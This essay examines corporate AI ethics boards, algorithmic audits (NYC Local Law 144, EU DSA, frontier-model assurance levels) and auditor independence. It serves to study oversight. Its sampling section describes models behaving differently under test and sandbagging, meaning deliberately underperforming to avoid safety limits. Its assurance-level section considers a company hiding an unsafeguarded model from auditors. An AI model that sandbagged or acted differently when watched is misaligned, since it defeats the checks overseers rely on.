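Companies have mostly chosen weaker arrangements than a research ethics committee. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, including a philosopher, a privacy researcher and a former diplomat. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss questions such as facial recognition, and Google was to publish a report of the discussions (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*).

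Staff objected almost immediately to one of the eight members, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates signed a petition for her removal, according to Common Dreams (2019). The privacy researcher, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after the announcement. We can't tell from this whether the council's advice would have been good or whether Google would have followed it. But the dispute fits the worry about disagreement, because both sides assumed that the choice of members would shape the advice.

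Google's in-house ethicists had far more access, but they depended on their employer. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team and in 2020 co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She set conditions for doing so and said she would otherwise arrange to leave. In December, Google told her it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research and fell short of the company's standard for publication.

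Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had been raising concerns about how Google treated Gebru and about race and gender inequality. Both accounts could be true, since a person can break a security rule while gathering evidence of a real grievance. In any case, Google decided what its ethicists could publish about technology it was developing and whether they kept their jobs.

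DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns, gave outsiders more freedom. In 2016 it appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers for DeepMind Health, whose app alerted hospital staff to patients in danger. The panel used its budget to commission its own security audit, and it published annual reports that criticised the company. But the reviewers had no say in whether the panel continued, and it ended after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb the team behind the app. DeepMind said that a panel set up for a British organisation was unlikely to suit a global one.

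### The board that changed Axon's products

The best-documented successes come from the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras. The board could only advise, and most of its members eventually resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine of them say the board led Axon to keep facial recognition out of its products, withdraw a new tool for collecting data from social media, and set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. The members are describing their own influence, but Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025), an Associated Press report, also credits the board with leading Axon to drop facial recognition in 2019.

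In spring 2022 the board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use only when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. It voted 8–4 against the trial. Because the members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need and began a public report.

Then, on 2 June, days after a gunman had killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by live-streaming cameras. The board had warned for years against this kind of constant surveillance. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup (2023) that he had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board first, as its operating principles required.

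Nine of the twelve members resigned within the week, and Axon paused the project. Smith had called the announcement the start of a public conversation. In Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, he regrets that the members left before the company could address their technical questions. His complaint is weaker because he announced the plan without first putting it to them.

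The resignations probably helped stop the plan for drones in schools, though it drew plenty of other criticism. But they also removed the people best placed to object the next time. Axon later bought a maker of military drones. In December 2025 it began testing facial recognition on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, with watch lists of about 7,000 people. Smith calls the trial early research, not a product launch, and says the technology has become much more accurate. Axon says a person must review every match. Friedman wants Axon to publish its evaluations and wants elected legislators to debate the technology first, but doesn't object to a pilot as such.

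The board's best-known success therefore lasted about six years. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a board that objects to an unreliable technology should be willing to reconsider once the technology improves. But outsiders can't judge whether it has improved enough without the evidence Friedman is asking for.

### Meta's reviewers lose their default veto

Few companies have given employees routine power to stop a launch. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its risk assessors this power. They were not ethicists by title, but they asked whether a new feature could harm children, violate privacy or spread misleading content. According to internal documents cited by the US broadcaster NPR, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*).

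According to their report, as The Public's Radio carried it, no update could reach billions of users under the old system until the assessors approved it. Under the new one, people would review a project only if the product team decided they should, for example because it raised new risks or the team wanted more feedback. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* adds that the software would judge each project from a questionnaire that the product team filled in. A risk the team hadn't thought of might be missing from the answers, and then nothing would prompt the software or a person to look for it.

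Meta disputes this, saying that it automates only low-risk decisions, that people still handle complex ones, and that EU products go through a separate process. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that NPR's report contained "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and that the plan had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. Meta's later account, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), describes software that finds relevant legal requirements, fills in documents and flags problems during development. Protti claims this helps teams address risks faster and more accurately.

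Some of this is sensible, because assessors who spend their days approving new button colours have less time for a chatbot aimed at teenagers. But Sherman's assurance is hard to reconcile with what followed. In late 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams and told staff in an internal memo that with better automation "we don't need as many roles" (quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). The accuracy claim is also Meta's assessment of its own process.

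### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI announced a council of eight outside researchers and clinicians on 14 October 2025. Most study mental health or child development, so they are closer to well-being experts than to moral philosophers. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council advises and asks questions, while the company remains responsible for its decisions. Before launching the council, OpenAI had consulted some members individually about parental controls for ChatGPT. They helped it choose which controls to build first and shaped the tone of the message parents receive when their teenager seems to be in distress.

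This is a real change to a product, but OpenAI had little reason to resist it. The council's next known advice was less welcome. Hours after introducing the council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a briefing in January 2026 at which the members unanimously opposed the plan. OpenAI had already told them that it meant to go ahead. The members feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would gain access. At one stage, the company's age-estimation software had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With some 100 million under-age users a week, that rate could let in about 12 million of them.

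In March OpenAI indefinitely shelved its plan for an erotic ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, lists several reasons besides the council's advice. Employees doubted that the product suited the company's mission, engineers struggled to filter out illegal content, and investors saw a risk to OpenAI's reputation for little profit. The article suggests investors may have been decisive. The council was arguably right and got the outcome it wanted, but the record doesn't show that its advice caused that outcome.

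Clinicians seem to have had a larger effect on how ChatGPT answers people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut the share of unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI defined "unsatisfactory" and measured the results itself. Still, the experts worked directly on the model's behaviour, which gave them more chances to change it than a briefing would.

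Chloé Bakalar, formerly chief ethicist at Meta, joined OpenAI in August 2025 and left in July 2026. No public account says that she left over a disagreement. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) reports that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that the company has no replacement, although the company says that several teams do ethics work as they develop its models. Spreading the work across teams has an advantage, since one ethicist can attend only a few of the meetings at a company that size. But engineers who are responsible for both ethics and a launch date have a reason to favour the launch when the two conflict.

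### Which powers made a difference

These advisers achieved changes without relying on a veto, and timing mattered more. Axon's board and OpenAI's council both succeeded on questions that the company had not yet settled, and both met resistance once a chief executive had promised a product in public. Axon's board met that resistance even though it had seen an early version of the drone plan. For advice to have a fair chance, advisers must see the actual proposal before anyone announces it, and the company must keep its promise to consult them.

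Ignoring advice has greater consequences for a company when its advisers can publish that advice. Axon's board could explain its objections to reporters and lawmakers, and the members valued this as much as their influence on the company. OpenAI's council gave an equally clear warning, but the public learned of it from a newspaper's sources. Gebru's dispute with Google began over whether she could publish.

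Advisers without a budget can look only at what the company shows them. The DeepMind reviewers could pay specialists to examine a system, which made them more like auditors than the other boards were. One panel that lasted about two years is too little evidence to say how much the money improved its advice.

Almost none of the ethicists in these cases were protected from dismissal. Google closed its council and parted with the leaders of its ethics team, and a reorganisation ended the DeepMind panel. Members of an unprotected board can resign in protest, as Axon's did, but only once. Fixed terms, with dismissal only for stated reasons, would let them stay and object again. The way a company selects and pays its advisers can weaken their judgement even if it never dismisses anyone.

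A veto is formally the strongest of these powers, but Meta's assessors lost most of theirs when the company redesigned its process. A research ethics committee's power is more secure because it comes from rules that the institution can't rewrite. None of these company bodies were backed by such rules, so we can't tell from their history how well that backing would work for a feed or a chatbot. No one has published how many harmful features Meta's assessors stopped or how many harmless ones they delayed.

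All of these cases are public because someone announced an ethics body or quarrelled with one. An embedded ethicist who talks a team out of a bad idea gets no press coverage, and neither does one the team ignores, so these cases can't show which of the four arrangements works best.

### Ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethicists to look responsible without letting them constrain it. The company gains a list of respected names and perhaps an argument against regulation. Meredith Whittaker, one of the researchers who opposed Google's council, used the term when Google dropped the council. She objected to the council's membership as well as its weakness, because she thought it made "room for bigotry".

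An ethics board that can't stop a product is convenient for the company. Axon could point to its board for years, then ignored the board on perhaps the most dangerous product the company had proposed. OpenAI introduced a council on well-being on the same day that its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a product the council would unanimously oppose. Neither case proves that the company was insincere. Altman's post surprised his own employees, which suggests poor coordination at least as much as a plan to deceive.

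The reply is that advice without a veto can still work, and Axon's board is the best evidence for it. Police forces went without facial recognition on Axon's cameras for six years, and a board created purely for show would hardly have kept the company from offering a product. The members also learned what Axon was considering and could warn others about it. They knew they were "advisory only" and thought the work worth doing until the company stopped consulting them. People who refuse to join any board without a veto avoid lending their names to a company, but they also give up the chance to learn about its plans.

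One board can deserve both descriptions at different times, so it is more useful to ask what happened to each piece of advice. A company could publish what its ethicists recommended, what it did in response, and why. This record would omit questions that nobody asked the ethicists, so they also need the right to choose some of their own topics. Axon's board had started writing a public report on the small drone trial when the company announced the large one.

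## How an audit works and what audits have found

Auditors compare a system with written criteria, so two auditors with the same evidence should reach much the same conclusion, whereas two good ethicists may disagree about the same system. This makes an audit easier to check than ethical advice, but an audit covers only the questions in its criteria.

### Audits and similar kinds of checking

An auditor may compare a system with a standard, and may also check whether an organisation's claims about itself are true. The definition of an audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes both tasks.

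People also use "audit" for related activities. An *evaluation* measures some property of a system, such as how often the housing assistant misfiles a repair request. It can be part of an audit, but it doesn't need a standard to compare the result with. In a *red-team exercise*, testers try to make the system fail and follow up any weakness they find. They may discover faults that nobody thought to write criteria for, but they don't learn how common those faults are. A *certification* is a statement that a system or organisation meets a standard. It is usually based on an audit, and it should lapse if the system changes substantially.

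An organisation can also audit itself, using staff who don't answer to the product team. These internal auditors know the system well and can start before launch, but Brundage and colleagues think they are not independent enough to reassure outsiders. A housing office that audits its software supplier is outside the supplier but has its own reasons to want the software to work. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, call this a second-party audit, and reserve "third-party" for independent certification bodies and public authorities.

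### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the city council hires an auditor to check the housing office's claim that its assistant treats all tenants fairly. She can't test this until somebody defines "fairly". After some discussion, the claim becomes that urgent repair requests from tenants who write uncertain English reach a caseworker within an hour as often as those from tenants who write fluent English.

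The criteria have to be specific. A request might count as urgent if two experienced inspectors independently say so, and a gap of more than two percentage points might count as a failure. The auditor should write the criteria down before she sees any results. Otherwise she could find a gap of three points and then decide that anything under five is acceptable. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and pass marks in advance.

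She then needs access to the complete logs, including answers that no caseworker saw, and permission to send test messages. If the office refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say she should count the refusal against it. She also chooses the sample herself, because the office would pick only cases it wanted her to see.

Much of the testing follows methods from financial auditing. Solarova and colleagues list five:

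- inspecting records, settings or samples of code;
- watching staff carry out a procedure;
- asking questions of people who know the system;
- confirming facts with third parties;
- repeating a procedure to see whether it gives the documented result.

For software, she would also test how it behaves. She might send two messages describing the same leak, one in fluent English and one in less fluent English, and compare their places in the queue.

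The office then gets a draft so that it can correct factual errors. It might show that twelve of the late requests arrived during a power cut, and she would check this and adjust her figures. It might also complain that two percentage points is too strict a limit. That complaint is about the criteria, not a factual error, so she should record it in the report and leave her conclusion unchanged.

The auditor has to state how sure she is of her conclusion. When accountants give *limited* assurance, they roughly mean that they found no sign the claim was wrong. When they give *reasonable* assurance, they mean that they gathered enough evidence to say it is right. The council would receive the full report, and the public might get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

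Finally, her report should recommend changes, and somebody has to test later whether the office fixed the problems she found. The report should also state which version of the assistant she examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the model, its filters or the tools it can use.

### How many cases an auditor has to read

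Suppose a system makes a certain mistake with probability *p* in each case, and an auditor reads *n* cases drawn at random. The probability that a single case is free of the mistake is 1 − *p*, so the probability that all of them are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Her chance of seeing the mistake at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the housing assistant makes a dangerous mistake in one request in a thousand, it makes about ten a month. An auditor who reads 100 requests has a 10% chance of seeing one. With 1,000 requests her chance is 63%, and she needs about 3,000 to reach 95%, which would take her 300 hours at six minutes each. As a rule of thumb, an auditor needs to read 3/*p* cases to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs at rate *p*.

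If she reads all 3,000 and finds no mistake, she can say with 95% confidence only that the assistant's mistake rate is below about one in a thousand, which could still mean several dangerous mistakes a month. If she notices only half of the mistakes she reads, she needs about 6,000 requests for the same confidence.

The formula assumes that each case she draws has the same chance of containing the mistake, whatever the others contain. This fails when mistakes cluster and she samples in blocks. Suppose all ten of the month's mistakes happened on one day, after a faulty update. If she picks nine days out of thirty and reads every request from them, she still reads about 3,000 requests, but her chance of finding the mistakes is only 30%. She could avoid this problem by drawing single requests from the whole month, though that wouldn't help if the faulty update came a month later.

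Mistakes can also cluster in a small group of tenants. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 messages mix English with Somali, and the assistant misfiles half of them. A random sample of 3,000 would include about six of these messages and three of the mistakes. She would be unlikely to notice from three mistakes in 3,000 messages that the assistant fails this group half the time. If she thought of the group beforehand, she could read all 20 messages in two hours.

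A larger sample doesn't help if the system behaves differently under test. The *p* in the formula is then the rate of mistakes during the test, and if that is zero, her chance of seeing a mistake is zero for any *n*. The reason may be innocent, such as a supplier giving her a test copy with stricter filters than the version tenants use. But Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test to avoid triggering a safety limit. They want auditors to verify that the tested version is the one in use, and companies to promise not to train on the auditors' test questions. Logs of real requests also help, provided the office hands over all of them, because they show what the assistant did when nobody was testing it.

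### Four levels of assurance

The housing assistant probably runs on a general-purpose model that another company built, and the city's auditor has no access to that company. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a business that uses such a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that develop the most capable models. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

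| Level | Typical access | What the auditor assumes about honesty | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, mostly testing one system from outside | The company's statements are largely true | Feasible, with early pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, internal documents, staff interviews | The company is not actively deceiving her, and the areas she samples are typical | Expected by early to mid-2026 |
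| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and decisions | The company may conceal things, but has not corrupted the monitoring; at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The company may use every opportunity to cheat | Not yet; possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates depended on large investments starting soon. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 was infeasible. Auditors would need to know that they had seen everything important, which is hard when someone can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick.

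Suppose a company offers the public a chatbot with strong safeguards but secretly trains a second model without any. An AAL-1 auditor tests the chatbot and correctly reports that its safeguards are strong. An AAL-2 auditor examines more of the company but could still miss a project she had no reason to sample. AAL-3 auditors would also track how the company uses its computing power, which should expose a large undisclosed training run. If the company had falsified its computing records skillfully enough, only an AAL-4 audit would be designed to detect the deception.

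The AAL-1 auditor's finding is true, but a reader who took it as a judgment of the whole company would be wrong. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*. It can happen without deceit, for example when an auditor checks several components separately and nobody tests them together.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It gives very uncertain cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, a million dollars or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the higher levels. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain work if companies had to buy audits. The paper describes its levels as preliminary sketches, so treating "AAL-2" as a quality mark would be premature.

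Even limited assessments have found problems. The paper reports that the British and American governments' AI institutes tested models before release and identified safety issues, which the developers then addressed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, and the paper counts this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

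### New York's hiring audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software. Its Local Law 144 covers tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (*DCWP AEDT FAQ*).

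The audit's main result is an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is

$$\frac{30/100}{50/100} = 0.6$$

US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although the employer may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

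The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1. For tools that give scores instead of selecting people, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviewed only the top 5%, nearly all the interviews could go to men even if men and women did equally well on this measure. The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

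Auditors may also combine data from several jobs and employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for this, because a combined ratio can hide what happens in each job. Here is a made-up example:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 (80%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Office | 20 of 100 (20%) | 7 of 50 (14%) | 0.70 |
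| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 97 of 200 (48.5%) | 0.97 |

Women are less likely than men to get either job, but more of them apply for the one that is easier to get, so the combined figure looks excellent.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. About 16% of the reports used invented test data instead of real applicants' records. Some auditors had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results could show almost nothing about the tool.

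A more common problem was that applicants had not stated their sex or race, which affected 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* further applicants gave no information, the group's true selection rate must lie between

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

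Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, so the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. If 40 more applicants don't state their sex, and the men's rate is held fixed, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.21. The lower limit applies if all 40 were women and the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit if all 40 were women and it selected them all.

In audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues admit that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resembled the known applicants in sex and race, the figure would fall to 28%. So a reader who sees a published ratio of 0.9 can't be sure the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

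In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8, a possible sign of discrimination. An audit that reports ratios for many groups, some of them small, will sometimes produce a low one by chance, so this figure doesn't show that half the tools discriminate. But each low ratio is a good reason to investigate, and few outsiders would have seen these results without the law.

### Employers that published nothing

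Most employers seem to have published no audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. Each student could spend up to 30 minutes on an employer, about as long as a dedicated job seeker might. After checking the students' finds and contacting employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

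The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

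Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. The researchers calculate that the fines for not publishing come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Nearly all of the 386 impact ratios they collected were above 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. The auditors also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. The published audits may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

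The city has done little to find out who is breaking the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting, which performs such bias audits itself, says in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the review covered July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one.

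The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The law makes this trouble likely, because enforcement relies on complaints and applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them together. This would stop employers from quietly replacing an old report with a new one at the same web address, as some have done. The change wouldn't affect employers who decide that the law doesn't apply to them, unless the city also limited their discretion to decide this.

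### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives companies less discretion over audits. Article 37 requires an independent audit of every very large online platform and search engine at least once a year. The auditors check whether the company meets all its duties under the Act, with "a reasonable level of assurance", as quoted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). They must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to the text of Article 37 in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). Unless the opinion is "positive", they must also recommend specific measures and a time frame. The European Commission receives the reports and can act on them.

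Solarova and colleagues read four reports from the first round, published in late 2024, and compared how the auditors had checked three rules. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and another accounting firm, KPMG, audited TikTok.

| Rule | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform ranks their feed | EY compared the feed before and after changing the settings | EY checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | KPMG could not get enough evidence about all the changes made during the period |
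| No profiling-based ads for users who are minors "with reasonable certainty" | EY reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures | EY took the age that users stated as reasonable certainty | KPMG gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because of Commission proceedings |
| No ads targeted by profiling with sensitive data, such as health | EY checked that advertisers could not select such data | EY noted that a contract assigned responsibility for an advertiser's data | KPMG tested that the system blocked ads containing banned keywords |

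Most of these checks establish that a control exists, but not that it works. Facebook treats a thirteen-year-old who claims to be nineteen as an adult, and under the auditors' definition, this is compliant. An advertiser who can't select "diabetes" might reach many of the same people by choosing several permitted interests, and none of the checks on sensitive data would detect this.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they lacked evidence, while other platforms received positive ones on evidence that looks no stronger. If this is a general pattern, it puts candid auditors at a disadvantage and gives platforms a reason to prefer auditors who are easily satisfied. But TikTok was the only one of the four platforms audited by KPMG, so the difference might come from the firm, the platform, or both. Auditors should also withhold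 a positive opinion when they lack evidence, so the fault would lie with the positive opinions given to the other platforms.

The researchers read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may describe better tests, and later audits may improve on these. The researchers also acknowledge that their interest in technical methods may lead them to stress gaps that an accountant would see differently.

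They recommend adding tests in which simulated users operate the platform and auditors record what it shows them. For example, an auditor could create two accounts for fifteen-year-olds, one that watches only football and one that watches only make-up videos. If the second account kept receiving more make-up ads than the first, this would suggest that the platform was profiling minors, whatever it had stated in its policy documents.

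In an earlier test of this kind, cited by Solarova and colleagues, TikTok gave false reasons for its recommendations. It showed accounts that had never posted a comment the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of their videos. An auditor who relied on these explanations to understand the ranking would have been misled. But small choices in how simulated users are set up, such as how long each account stays online, can change the result, so auditors would need to repeat the test with different settings.

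### Whether the auditors are good enough

Some of the New York audits contained mistakes that a reader could find without access to the software. Gerchick and colleagues found tables in which a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the law defines the ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. Many auditors had apparently left some groups out when finding the highest rate, so the cause may be unclear rules as much as carelessness. Cen and Alur observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

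Concerns about auditors' competence predate the first results of these laws. In 2022, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed the young field in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, and their recommendations included formal evaluation and perhaps accreditation of algorithmic auditors. Practitioners have since formed groups such as the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum has produced a first standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work and limits on access and publication. These disclosures help readers interpret a report, but they don't establish that the auditor is competent.

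Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers. Every accredited auditor would have to show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity, since few people know enough about both to audit a company alone. Firms could also be accredited, based on their staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under a lead auditor, which would let graduate students and other academics help while qualified people are scarce.

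Such an examination would probably prevent the arithmetic mistakes in New York, but it may not identify auditors who can find a hidden fault in an unfamiliar system. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want an oversight body that can inspect audits and withdraw accreditation, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. One way to inspect an audit is to have another auditor repeat it with the same access.

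If two auditors disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake or the criteria are unclear. If they agree, they may both have missed the same fault, especially if they learned the same methods. An accrediting body could also test auditors with planted errors, as an office can test its caseworkers. It could build a copy of a hiring tool with known faults, such as marking down applicants from a single district, and count how many each auditor finds. It could include a few tools without such faults to identify auditors who report problems in every tool.

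## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor who finds every planted fault in an accreditation test may still leave a real fault out of her report if including it would lose her a client. A company can put pressure on an auditor in several ways, so she can be independent in some respects but not others.

### Six questions to ask about an auditor

- Appointment: could the company have chosen someone else once it guessed what this auditor would say?
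- Payment: would she earn less, now or later, if her conclusion were bad for the company?
- Access: can the company delay, narrow or end her access because it dislikes her findings?
- Publication: can she publish a finding that the company would rather keep quiet?
- Next job: does she, or anyone on her team, hope to work for the company?
- Social ties: would a harsh report hurt a friend, a partner or a former colleague?

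An auditor who takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. The research group METR doesn't take fees from AI companies, but according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan quotes other evaluators with the same worry as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

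A company can also weaken an audit by limiting the auditor's access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models know about biology, agreed to five working days with an OpenAI model before its release but got four, according to NPR. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Social ties are the hardest to test for because they don't appear in contracts, and they can bias even an auditor who has nothing to fear. If her former flatmate runs the safety team, she may be too easily convinced by his explanations.

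### When a false pass pays

A simple model shows how the financial ties work. Suppose an auditor has found that a system should fail. Let *B* be the value of the business she keeps if she passes it anyway, *p* the chance that somebody detects the false pass, and *L* what she then loses in fines, other clients or her licence. A false pass pays when

$$B > pL$$

If *B* is $200,000 and *L* is $1,000,000, the chance of detection must exceed 20% to deter her.

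The threshold rises if she also skips the testing, because she saves the cost of the work. If that cost is $50,000, a false pass gains her $250,000 and the chance of detection must exceed 25%. Delay raises the threshold more. If she does the testing but the loss would come ten years from now, and she discounts the future at 10% a year, losing $1,000,000 then is equivalent to losing about $386,000 today. The chance of detection must then exceed about 52%.

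The usual remedies work on different terms. All figures below are invented and start from the original 20%.

| Remedy | What it changes | Example | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body assigns the auditor | Lowers *B*, since the company can't reward her with more work | *B* falls to $50,000 | 5% |
| Companies pay into a common pool | Lowers *B* only if the company also stops choosing the auditor | The company still chooses, so *B* stays the same | 20% |
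| Rotation after a fixed term | Limits *B* to the years that remain | Two years of business at stake, not four | 10% |
| Cooling-off period before she may join the company | Removes a hoped-for job from *B* | The job was worth $80,000 of *B* | 12% |
| A licence that an authority can revoke | Raises *L* | *L* doubles | 10% |
| A bonus for accuracy | Raises *L*, since an inaccurate auditor forfeits it | The bonus is $250,000 | 16% |
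| Back-checks, in which somebody repeats part of her work | Raises *p* | *p* rises to 30% | 20%, which *p* now exceeds |

Since *p* multiplies *L*, even a huge fine won't deter anyone if no one checks. The model doesn't describe the many auditors who would refuse to sign a false report at any price, or those who would shade their conclusions without weighing the gains and risks. A company that can no longer reward an auditor with contracts might offer her a bribe, which would raise *B* again.

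### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these remedies comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm had to give up a plant after three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so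 some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
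- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
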